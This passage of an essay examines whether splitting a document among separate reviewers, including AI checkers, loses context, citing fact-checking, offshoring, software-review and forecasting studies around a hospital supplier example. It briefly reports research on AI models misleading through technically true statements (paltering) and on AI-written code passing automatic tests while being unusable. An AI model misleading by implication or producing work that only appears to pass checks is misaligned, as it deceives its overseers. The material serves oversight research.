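Checking the order of events made up for what was lost by dividing the text, but added little more. DoveScore did one point better overall than reading the whole text at once, but slightly worse on the hardest stories (57.9 against 58.6). The test used GPT-4o mini, which is more than two years old, and a current model might do much better when it reads the whole text. DoveScore's designers also knew which relation between the facts was broken, so they could check for it. An order check would not find the clash between monthly discounts and weekly deliveries, because the hospital report doesn't put any events in the wrong order.

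### What readers infer from true statements

The rearranged stories mislead because people read more into a text than it asserts. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading, but someone who checks its two halves separately will find both true.

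In logic, "and" means only that both statements are true, so splitting them loses nothing. In ordinary language, readers also draw conclusions from the order of the statements and from the writer's decision to mention them together, and no single statement contains those conclusions. For example, the hospital report might state that the supplier has had no critical deficiencies since it changed its management. This could be true but misleading if the supplier had none before the change either.

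A valid logical step can even turn a true statement into a misleading one. Chan and colleagues imagine a fact-checking system that knows tariffs on France will rise by 10%. It could prove that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will rise, because an "either/or" statement is true when one side is true. But readers would conclude that other countries might also face higher tariffs, which the evidence doesn't support.

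Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems. They note that a way of splitting claims could preserve truth without preserving what readers infer. They also found no criterion in those works that would guarantee even that splitting preserves truth.

Leaving things out can have the same effect. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Psychologists call the deliberate version paltering, and *JANUS* (2026) tests for similar distortion in messages that AI models write from true facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), AI agents discussed news stories, and losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading even when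 many survived. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing comparisons, consequences and background.

Human fact-checkers already have a category for this, "half true." On the scale in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), it covers statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context. A reviewer who checks one sentence at a time can seldom use that label properly, because they need to know what the sentence left out.

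Chan and colleagues propose having an AI model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, then checking those inferences too. From the price comparison, a model might list "the hospital will save 8%", which a reviewer could check against the delivery schedule. The proposal is still a sketch. Models may invent inferences that no reader would draw, and a system can't reject every inference that lacks a logical proof, because many such inferences are reasonable. If an official says that interest rates may rise, for instance, it is sensible to conclude that they may not.

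### Whether splitting claims helps fact-checkers

These failures don't settle whether dividing a claim is worthwhile, since checkers can also misjudge undivided claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a model didn't divide a complex statement, it tended to accept all of it even if the evidence supported only part. Fact-checking researchers have compared the two approaches directly, with mixed results.

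Hu and colleagues tested several ways of splitting claims, using checkers of different strength. The table shows accuracy, averaged across true and false claims so that guessing would score 50%. The method that produced fewer pieces kept only claims it classified as verifiable, while the other broke the text into the smallest possible facts.

| Text | Checker | Not split | Fewer pieces | More pieces |
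|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | Weaker | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | Stronger | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | Weaker | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | Stronger | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting into many pieces cost the stronger checkers 7 to 9 points. Weaker checkers gained a little or stayed about level. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. If a checker's accuracy is *A* on the whole text and *A′* on the simpler pieces, splitting changes the result by

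*A′*(1 − *E*) − *A*(1 − *e*)

where *e* is the chance that a search returns bad evidence for the whole text, and *E* is the combined error from splitting it and searching for evidence on every piece. Take a weak checker that is right 65% of the time on whole texts and 85% on pieces, with *e* at 5%. Splitting helps as long as *E* stays below about 27%. For a strong checker that scores 88% on whole texts and 92% on pieces, *E* must stay below about 9%. These figures are only illustrative, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

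They varied the text length and the number of pieces. For single sentences, performance fell steadily from 0.94 undivided to 0.85 with nine pieces, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 undivided to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Long reports may therefore benefit from some division, though very fine division could remove the benefit.

Hu and colleagues found that when splitting caused a mistake, the pieces had often lost context. One method turned a passage about a Russian fighter jet into pieces such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. The other method dropped the sentence about what the jet's success would depend on. Having a model look for such errors and revise the pieces raised the worst result in the table's last row from 57.9 to 67.0.

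Questions can introduce a different error by taking something for granted. Asking a reviewer when the supplier fixed its six deficiencies presupposes that it fixed them. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) improved results by up to 2% to 5% with questions that avoided such presuppositions.

Newer systems may split text more reliably. *VetScore* examined 120 passages and found splitting problems in only 11, mostly minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores. But it checked whether the pieces matched each passage, not whether a set of accurate pieces gives a fair picture.

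### Matching the evidence to the pieces

The evidence accompanying each piece also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, February 2026) reports on 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. An AI model split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Human annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the passages in news articles that settled it. Another model then judged the original claims, with different amounts of help. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

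| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with their correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with their correct verdicts, and only the matching evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with only the matching evidence, and no verdicts | 0.549 |

Splitting with matched evidence improved the score by about 0.06, but only when the model also received the correct verdict on every sub-claim, which an overseer wouldn't have. Without those verdicts, splitting did slightly worse than leaving the claim whole. On a separate collection of claims, where the model had neither matched evidence nor verdicts, splitting reduced the score from 0.755 to 0.688. On claims about COVID-19, splitting made little difference.

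The matching itself also required context. The annotators could choose the right passages for each sub-claim because they had the full articles.

Akhter and colleagues also tried replacing the correct verdicts with a model's own. They compared a model that answered "unverified" for 16% of sub-claims with a simpler one that did so for 35%. The simpler model was much worse at judging sub-claims, but led to nearly the same final score when the evidence was matched. The results varied widely between runs, so this is only weak evidence that answering "can't tell" does less damage than giving a wrong verdict. Still, the director could easily offer the reviewers that option.

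Matching evidence to each piece of a claim is also risky, because the passages may support every piece but not the whole claim. Suppose the report states that the supplier delivered antibiotics to a nearby hospital every week last year. One document shows that it delivered bandages there every week, and another shows that it sent antibiotics once. Together, the documents cover the supplier, the product, the hospital and the weekly schedule, but neither shows weekly deliveries of antibiotics.

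Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, studied this problem by making models look for separate evidence of who, what, when, where, why and how. This rigid form seriously reduced accuracy on short claims. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, but recovered to 78.7% when it checked the evidence it had found against the full claim. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the form had reduced accuracy, this check recovered 53% of the loss.

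The form seems to have done more harm than splitting itself. When Gemma 2 split the same short claims into however many simple facts they contained, it scored 93.3%, better than with the claims left whole. The hospital's director might do better to let the number of questions depend on each chapter's contents than to give every reviewer the same checklist.

Division also led one model to cite better evidence for its verdicts, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. On one set of claims with evidence from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B was right 67% of the time when it judged claims whole and 51% of the time with the rigid form. But among its "supported" verdicts, an automatic check found that the cited evidence supported the claim in only 30% of cases when it judged claims whole, compared with 73% with the rigid form. An overseer who wants to audit the reasons for a verdict might accept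 some loss of accuracy for better evidence, though probably not this much.

*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to combine pieces, which is to map which subquestions depend on which, answer the independent ones first, and write those answers into a shorter version of the original question. With this method, GPT-4o mini scored 80.6% on questions that require several linked facts, 3.4 points higher than o3-mini, a stronger model. In the hospital, someone would first settle how often the supplier will deliver, then tell everyone whose part depends on it. Like the director's matrix, though, the method can't account for a dependency that goes unnoticed.

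The director could also copy Dey and Collomosse's extra step by adding a thirteenth reviewer, who would collect the passages the other twelve relied on and decide whether together they justify switching suppliers. This reviewer could catch the conflict over deliveries, but only if the price reviewer had quoted the monthly discount and the storage reviewer had quoted the weekly schedule.

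## Rework, delay and added cost

Suppose the thirteenth reviewer also misses the conflict over deliveries, and the hospital signs the contract. In the third week a lorry brings a month's supply of refrigerated drugs to a cold room that holds about a week's. The hospital has to rent storage and renegotiate the contract, and it loses most of the 8% saving.

Nobody can count missing context directly, but people can count some of its consequences. Each count has a blind spot.

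| Sign | In the hospital | When it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the reviewer | "How often does the supplier deliver?" | The reviewer suspects nothing |
| Returned or corrected work | The director sends back a verdict that answers the wrong question | Nobody checks, or an assistant fixes it unseen |
| Delay | A verdict arrives a week late | The reviewer guesses instead of waiting |
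| Failure after delivery | The drugs don't fit in the cold room | Nobody connects the failure with the review |

Any of these counts can fall because the work improved or because people stopped checking. A rise in questions may even be a good sign if reviewers used to guess instead of asking.

### When delegating saves time

Delegating a task saves the sender time if

*B* + *C* + *pR* < *T*

where *B* is the time the sender spends briefing and answering questions, *C* is the time spent checking the result, *p* is the chance that the result needs rework, *R* is the sender's time on that rework, and *T* is how long the sender would take to do the task alone.

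At the carmaker that sent its crash models to India, the left-hand side came to about ten hours per task. The calculation below for each sending centre assumes that the senders would have needed as long to do the tasks themselves as they expected the tasks to take.

| | All tasks | From Mexico | From the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected length (hours) | 77 | 126 | 50 |
| Sender's time on briefing and rework | 10 | 13 | 8 |
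| Sender's time saved | 67 | 113 | 42 |

Delegating would still have saved the senders a lot of time even if they could have done the tasks in half the time they estimated. The US figure leaves out the coordinators' hours, but a coordinator would have had to spend 42 hours on an average task to cancel the saving.

The firm also had to pay the engineers in India, so its own break-even point was different. If they took the expected 77 hours, the firm saved money as long as an hour of their time cost less than 87% of an hour at home (67 ÷ 77), not counting the coordinators' pay. That percentage falls when the work takes longer than expected.

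These were large tasks, though, and a brief doesn't shrink in proportion to the work it describes. Suppose the hospital's director spends 30 minutes writing each brief and 20 minutes reading each verdict, and one verdict in four takes another hour to correct. That averages 65 minutes per part, or 13 hours for twelve parts. If the director splits every part in two, making 24, each brief might still take 25 minutes, each verdict 15, and each correction half an hour. The total rises to 19 hours for a report of the same length.

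The rule doesn't cover parts the director couldn't check at all, such as the dosing data. The director delegates those parts to get an answer, not to save time.

The rule also leaves out errors that nobody finds. A sender who never checks the work spends no time on checking or rework, so delegation appears to save a lot of time. A fuller version would add the chance of an undetected error multiplied by the hours it would later take up. If one part in a hundred has an undetected flaw that later takes up 1,000 hours of the hospital's time, that adds ten hours per part, as much as the carmaker's engineers spent on briefing and rework together.

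### Delay, and the number of people involved

Delay is the easiest of the four signs to measure, because software firms keep dated records of every change. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) used such records from two departments of Lucent, the telecommunications company whose British and German teams struggled to combine their components. Each record covered one requested change, such as a new feature or a bug fix. Herbsleb and Mockus measured the time between the first and last code submissions for each change.

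| | One site | More than one site |
|---|---|---|
| Department A (Britain, Germany, India) | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Department B (US, Ireland) | 7 days | 18 days |

The researchers finished analysing the first department before they looked at the second, which had different people, sites and software. In both departments, changes that crossed sites took about two and a half times as long as changes made at a single site.

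A survey in the first department suggested that waiting was one cause. Developers who needed information, a discussion or a decision said they had been held up about twice in the past month by colleagues at their own site and about twice by colleagues at another site. The delays averaged 0.9 days within a site and 2.4 days between sites.

Herbsleb and Mockus found that changes involving more than one site took no longer than single-site changes that were similar in other respects, including the number of people who worked on them, the amount of code submitted, and how many parts of the system they touched.

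Splitting work between sites seems to have delayed changes by involving more people. Changes that crossed sites involved more people than comparable changes at one site, and changes with more people took longer. This held even after Herbsleb and Mockus left out changes made by one person working alone. They also considered whether cross-site changes took longer because they were larger or spread through more parts of the system. The data supported neither explanation, because cross-site changes were not notably larger or more widespread once the other factors were taken into account.

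So the extra people are probably part of how the split causes delay. Comparing only changes with equal numbers of people would leave out that part of the effect.

Herbsleb and Mockus offer several explanations, which they call speculative, for why more people get involved. A developer who can't find the right expert at another site may recruit two people who each know half of what is needed. Someone who can't get five minutes of advice may have to ask the expert to make the change. Misunderstood requests lead to incomplete work that others must finish, and developers who don't know what the other site is doing create conflicts that somebody has to resolve. These explanations are plausible given the survey, in which developers dealt with 16 people at their own site and about five elsewhere in an average week, and found distant colleagues harder to identify and reach.

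Developers were no more likely to report unclear assignments or disagreements about priorities with distant colleagues than with local ones. Distant colleagues may have misunderstood each other no more often than local ones did, or they may not have noticed their misunderstandings, as with the two Lucent developers who discovered their conflict by chance.

The departments didn't get better at separating their work, either. In the first department, the share of changes that crossed sites rose from about 12% to 23% over two and a half years. In the second, it varied between 24% and 45% with no clear trend.

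### Windows Vista

Changes that take longer can still be good. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) counted the failures that each of more than 3,000 program files in Windows Vista produced in the six months after release. A few thousand Microsoft developers wrote the operating system in 59 buildings across three continents. The researchers classed a file as distributed if no single location contributed at least 75% of the changes to it.

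Distributed files had about 9% more failures. Among files with the same number of developers, the difference was 4.6%, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If distributing the work was partly why those files had more developers, as it seems to have been at Lucent, 9% is the fairer estimate of its full effect, but even that is small. The distributed files were about as large, complex and interconnected as the others, so Microsoft hadn't simply kept the hard parts together.

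Files written by people who worked farther apart did not always have more failures. Compared with files written in one building, those written on one campus by people who used different cafeterias had 16% more failures, and those written across continents had 5% fewer. After adjusting for team size, the cafeteria difference fell to about 4%, and the difference for files written across continents was no longer significant.

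Herbsleb and Mockus cite older research by T. Allen, who found that engineers with offices 30 metres apart communicated almost as rarely as those separated by many miles. Putting all twelve of the hospital's reviewers on one corridor would achieve little if they didn't talk to each other.

Vista's developers held conference calls between sites, and each week a different site stayed late or started early for them. They all worked for one firm and had used the same tools and procedures for years. Each file had a clear owner, and one engineer typically made about half the changes to it. Experienced staff moved from the US to India early in the project, and people at different sites often had the same manager. Bird and colleagues suspect that these practices kept failures down, though their study didn't test this, and they would not expect the same result from outsourced work.

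Bird and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Microsoft's Vista, which found that a file's failures were strongly related to how its developers were spread across the company's organisational units. They conclude that organisational differences indicate software quality much better than geographic location does.

The two studies suggest that an overseer should worry less about where reviewers are than about their number and the connections between them. AI reviewers have no time zones and can answer in seconds, so they could avoid most of the waiting that Lucent's developers reported, if the system lets them ask questions. Copies of one model also share tools and training, as Vista's developers did. But an isolated reviewer cannot call colleagues or consult a file's owner, and has no common manager who might notice a conflict. Dividing the work also increases the number of reviewers, and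 the number of people involved was the factor most closely tied to Lucent's delays.

### What clients pay beyond the contract

Lucent and Microsoft kept the work inside the firm. When a client hires a supplier, it pays the supplier's bill and also spends its own staff's time on the work. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied the second kind of cost in six projects at a large German financial institution. They found four sources of it:

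- **Specification and design:** working out and writing down what the software must do.
- **Knowledge transfer:** teaching the supplier's staff about the bank's business and systems.
- **Control:** checking that the work meets the bank's needs.
- **Coordination:** fitting together the people and work on both sides.

The costs were mostly higher where the supplier had to know things particular to the bank.

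| Project | Knowledge of the bank needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| Billing for corporate customers | High | High |
| Maintaining a payments platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintaining corporate customers' access | Medium | Low |
| Building a financial web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

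The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the bank's business unit no longer knew about. Its documentation was enormous but had gaps. The bank had expected the supplier to understand the old programs by using its own analysis tools, but the supplier depended heavily on the bank's help. The web portal, by contrast, mostly needed general technical skill.

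The customer-access project cost less than expected for a project that required so much knowledge. Two of the supplier's staff, including the project leader, had already worked on a related project for the bank. They knew the bank's systems and the dependencies between them, so the bank had less to explain.

Dibbern and colleagues found little opportunism, which economists often use to explain such costs. An opportunistic supplier might cut corners or exploit the client's dependence on it, so the client has to watch it. The suppliers' staff seemed motivated and tried hard, but often misunderstood what the bank needed. The main exception was staffing, because suppliers sent inexperienced graduates or moved people between projects without warning the bank. One project manager complained that a key person had learned a great deal and then left for good.

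Where teaching failed, the bank turned to what Dibbern and colleagues call knowledge substitution, in which the client writes instructions so detailed that the supplier can follow them without understanding the business. The supplier has less to learn, but somebody at the client must do the thinking instead. The bank had expected the current-account supplier to do 60% of the work, but according to a manager on the business side, the bank ended up doing 70% itself. On the billing project, it took back every task except programming.

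An overseer who writes very precise subtask prompts is also practising knowledge substitution. To tell the price reviewer which delivery schedule to use, which discounts to ignore and how to treat transport costs, the director has to analyse most of the price comparison first, which leaves the reviewer little to add beyond arithmetic.

The bank's experience is better evidence of the kinds of extra cost than of their size. The bank never logged the hours its staff spent supporting the suppliers, and one project manager said of the original cost estimates, "Nobody is doing the tracking." Dibbern and colleagues therefore rated each project's extra costs as low, medium or high from interviews. They checked the ratings against the number of remarks about each cost, and the bank's project managers agreed with the ratings. However, six projects at one bank can't show what is typical.

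### Why managers underestimate the cost

*Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) used survey data on 531 tasks that 183 American and European firms had moved abroad, including call centres, IT, engineering, accounting and personnel work. On average, firms saved 6.7 percentage points less than they had expected, for example about 23% of a task's cost instead of 30%.

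Individual cases varied widely around the average. In 52% of cases the firm saved what it had expected, in 27% it fell short by up to ten points, and in the remaining 21% it fell short by more. Larsen and colleagues removed the few cases that beat expectations, so the survey results overstate how much firms overestimated their savings overall.

They argue that managers miss costs because they can't foresee all the links between tasks that moving work creates. A firm that breaks research into five tasks and sends them to three countries has to manage links that didn't exist when one department did everything. Managers compare wages for each task, but the cost of managing these links doesn't belong to any single task, so it is easy to leave out of the estimate.

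The results fit this argument, though the two kinds of offshoring differed. When firms kept the work in their own foreign offices, their estimates were worse if they had spread many services and employees over many countries. When they hired suppliers, the complexity of the work itself mattered more. Estimates for outsourced work were also worse when a service was closely tied to the client's own processes, and better when it was fairly standard. Attention to redesigning the whole process reduced the errors that came with complexity, and there was some evidence that experience did too.

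Complexity and the other factors the researchers measured together accounted for only 34% of the variation in estimation errors for firms' own foreign offices and 20% for outsourced work. The complexity measure was also rough, because suppliers rated each type of service in general rather than the particular job.

An overseer could make the same mistake by budgeting for twelve reviewers and twelve briefs but not for the time it takes to work out that prices depend on storage.

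### How thin the offshoring data are

These studies give no error rate for business process outsourcing, the supplier-run payroll, claims and support work that most resembles a stream of small, repeated judgements. Larsen and colleagues cover some of that work but measure only money. According to Larsen's later study, Srikanth and Puranam's survey of 126 offshored processes measured performance as cost reductions or improvements soon after the move. Neither measure shows how many payslips or claims decisions were wrong, or how many of those errors happened because the worker lacked context.

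Round percentages need care for the same reason. Dibbern and colleagues cite two publications from 2004 for the claim that about half of offshore projects save nothing or cost more than before. Larsen and colleagues found that about half of the projects in their data saved less than their managers had hoped, which is a much milder failure.

The carmaker's logs are still the best direct measurements of rework, but they cover only one firm's crash models, so an overseer couldn't apply their rework rate to hospital reports or AI research.

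### Code that passes its tests

Software is a better place to measure rework by AI systems, because the same code can go through a narrow automatic check and then a review by someone who knows the whole project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written automatic tests, which the agent couldn't see. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was usable by the projects without further work.

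The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. A project's maintainers expect both from any contributor, but the original tests checked only whether the new function worked.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four. By the break-even rule, that leaves about 52 of the original 78 minutes for briefing the agent and checking its code. Across all 15 submissions, repairs would take an average of 42 minutes, which leaves 36. A maintainer who needs longer than that to brief the agent and check its code would save time by doing the task alone. People outside the projects made these repair estimates, and METR calls them very rough.

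In the second, larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. METR therefore scored models relative to that rate, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem.

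A reviewer's rejection doesn't always mean that the work was bad. METR attributes the result for human changes partly to differences in taste, which seems right, since the maintainers rated most of those changes as nearly ready. Missing context may also have contributed, because the maintainers judged old changes without the usual automatic checks and outside the original discussion.

Tests can also reject valid code. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that the problems often grew out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The written problem, the accepted code and the tests don't always form a self-contained task, and a test may accept only one solution when others would work. In a small check by METR, maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid code for one of 27 problems.

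The 2026 comparison shows that a narrow check can overstate how much finished work an overseer has received, but METR doesn't claim that AI models can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

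### More code, and the same share of reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no rise in how much code was later undone at a software company whose technology chief had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. A rise might be expected if about half of test-passing AI code isn't acceptable. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes to the company's code between January 2024 and April 2026. Ten months after the order, output per developer had nearly doubled and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

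Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before but 1.8 times as many changes, so the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers also weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next week or two. Bug fixes overall grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier number, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new AI code.

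This doesn't contradict METR's results, because the reversal rate mainly measures mistakes bad enough for somebody to notice and undo. The company's developers could correct the AI's work before submitting it and again after a review, and awkward or poorly documented code may stay in use for years without anyone reversing it.

People were also looking less closely. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

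| Share of changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all changes without commenting, both before and after. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that counting reversals misses many defects, system failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

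Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be writing less. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, human reviewers still looked at about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, as in early 2024. But by June 2026 they wrote less than half as many comments per line of code on those changes, and 36% as many on changes made with AI. This decline makes a low count of reported problems harder to interpret, because the code may be better or the reviewing may be less careful.

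Using AI to review code may not ease the load on the remaining human reviewers. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that developers who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the volume of code. Interviews suggested that people may turn to these tools because they are already overloaded, so the survey could have missed a benefit.

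He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases the company had created since 2022. In older codebases the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. But old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, and an AI agent would have as much trouble learning them as the German bank's supplier did with the old current-account system.

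The hospital's director could get a more reliable count of failures than complaints provide by having someone recheck a few approved parts, chosen at random, with the whole report open. If the rechecks keep finding problems like the one with the cold room, the low number of complaints was misleading. Each part would take hours of reading to recheck, so the sample would have to be small.

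## Which judgements survive division

Rechecking approved parts against the whole report takes hours, so the director would like to know which judgements need it most. Some judgements are almost as good when reviewers see only one part, and dividing a judgement can even improve it.

### Ratings combined by a formula

The best evidence for dividing a judgement comes from research on predicting how people will do at work or in education. Neumann et al. (2021) distinguish two ways of combining information about a candidate. In holistic combination, someone weighs all the information in their head. In mechanical combination, a formula gives each item, such as a test score or an interview rating, an explicit weight. The weights can be equal, as in the Apgar score for newborn babies, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

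In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies that compared predictions made by formula with experts' holistic predictions. The formulas did better, even against experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.28 for the experts', an improvement of more than 50%. The practical difference in choosing between candidates is smaller. If both predictions and performance follow a bell curve, the formula would pick the better of two random candidates about 65% of the time and the experts about 59%.

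Experts sometimes match or beat formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of the two, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of them, experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close.

The experts usually had enough information. According to *What Paul Meehl might say about graduate school admissions*, many of the studies gave them everything the formula used. They did worse than the formula partly because they were inconsistent. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 clinicians by weighting test results roughly as each clinician did. The formulas were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same weights to every patient.

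The exact weights often matter less than choosing the right factors. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' ratings of prisoners predicted almost nothing about their behaviour after release. A formula using three facts from the prisoners' records did somewhat better.

These studies mostly divide how information is weighed, but a factored evaluation also divides who sees it. In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study, pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features of each sample, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings did. The pathologists could evidently see what mattered and were poor at weighing it. However, each of them saw the whole sample, while an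 evaluator in a factored evaluation may see only part of the material.

Daniel Kahneman found a way to use both kinds of judgement when he redesigned interviews for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, so that one impression wouldn't influence the others. The total predicted recruits' performance much better than the old overall impressions had. The interviewers disliked working this way, so Kahneman let them add an intuitive score at the end. That score predicted performance as well as the total did. The hospital's director could copy this by having one person score all twelve parts separately and then judge the whole.

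A formula works when people already know the relevant factors, those factors keep roughly the same importance from case to case, and past outcomes show whether the formula is right. A large employer can check its formula against thousands of staff, but the hospital may have changed its drug supplier only three times, which gives it little to check a formula against. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the consequences of many strategic decisions take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to particular actions. An overseer of AI research would have the same trouble learning which flaws deserve the most weight.

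Formulas also leave out unusual facts. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, the supplier's only factory could burn down in the week of the review, and the twelve scores would not reflect it. Still, the experts in these studies were free to overrule the numbers and usually did worse, so they must often have made exceptions that were not justified.

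### Splitting an estimate

People can also divide a single estimate. In 1975, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some answered directly. Others estimated the components, such as the number of families and the share that owned a camera, which the researchers then multiplied. Splitting the question generally made the estimates more accurate, especially when people knew little about the subject.

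The method works because errors in different components partly cancel. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but people can estimate each of three components to within a factor of two. If the three errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight, which is hardly better than the direct guess.

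In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested when splitting helps, using 280 people and ten problems. Splitting improved estimates of extreme and uncertain quantities but often worsened estimates of more familiar ones. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in fact-checking systems, where splitting was more likely to help a weak checker than a strong one.

### What a list leaves out

Multiplying the components of an estimate requires a complete list of them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list is incomplete. They used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to show the ways a system can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for things such as the battery, starting system, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each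 branch.

Some people received a tree missing three of its main branches. They should have moved those failures to "all other problems". Judging by the answers of people with the full tree, this would have raised that category's share from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it to only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

The hospital's director faces the same risk with the list of twelve parts. Adding "anything else?" as a thirteenth question would help less than it seems, because the fault trees already had a similar catch-all branch.

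Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect in 1994. In one study, they asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%. Describing an event in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

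Unpacking can make estimates more accurate, as it did for the students, since about nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. But it also means that an overseer can change a plan's apparent risk by choosing how finely to divide it. If twelve reviewers each see an independent 5% chance of a serious problem, their estimates imply a 46% chance of at least one, while a single reader of the whole plan might have said 15%. The single reader may have forgotten some problems, or the twelve reviewers may each have given a small number because someone asked them for one.

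### Marking by preset criteria

Teachers have argued for decades about a similar division in marking. A rubric lists separate criteria, often weighted, and the marker scores each one. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that this can miss quality that markers plainly see. A marker may find a piece of work brilliant, score it faithfully against the criteria, and get a mediocre total. Work that the marker finds mediocre can also get a high total.

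Sadler gives several reasons why adding more criteria won't solve this. The criteria overlap, so nobody can score them independently. Any list is also a selection from a much larger set, and some of the criteria left out matter only for a particular piece of work, so the marker can't know to include them beforehand. The hospital report could meet every criterion its director wrote down and still omit the option of asking the present supplier for a discount. A good reader would notice the omission at once, but probably wouldn't have thought to list the discount in a rubric. Sadler would have markers judge the whole work first and then explain the judgement with whichever criteria apply.

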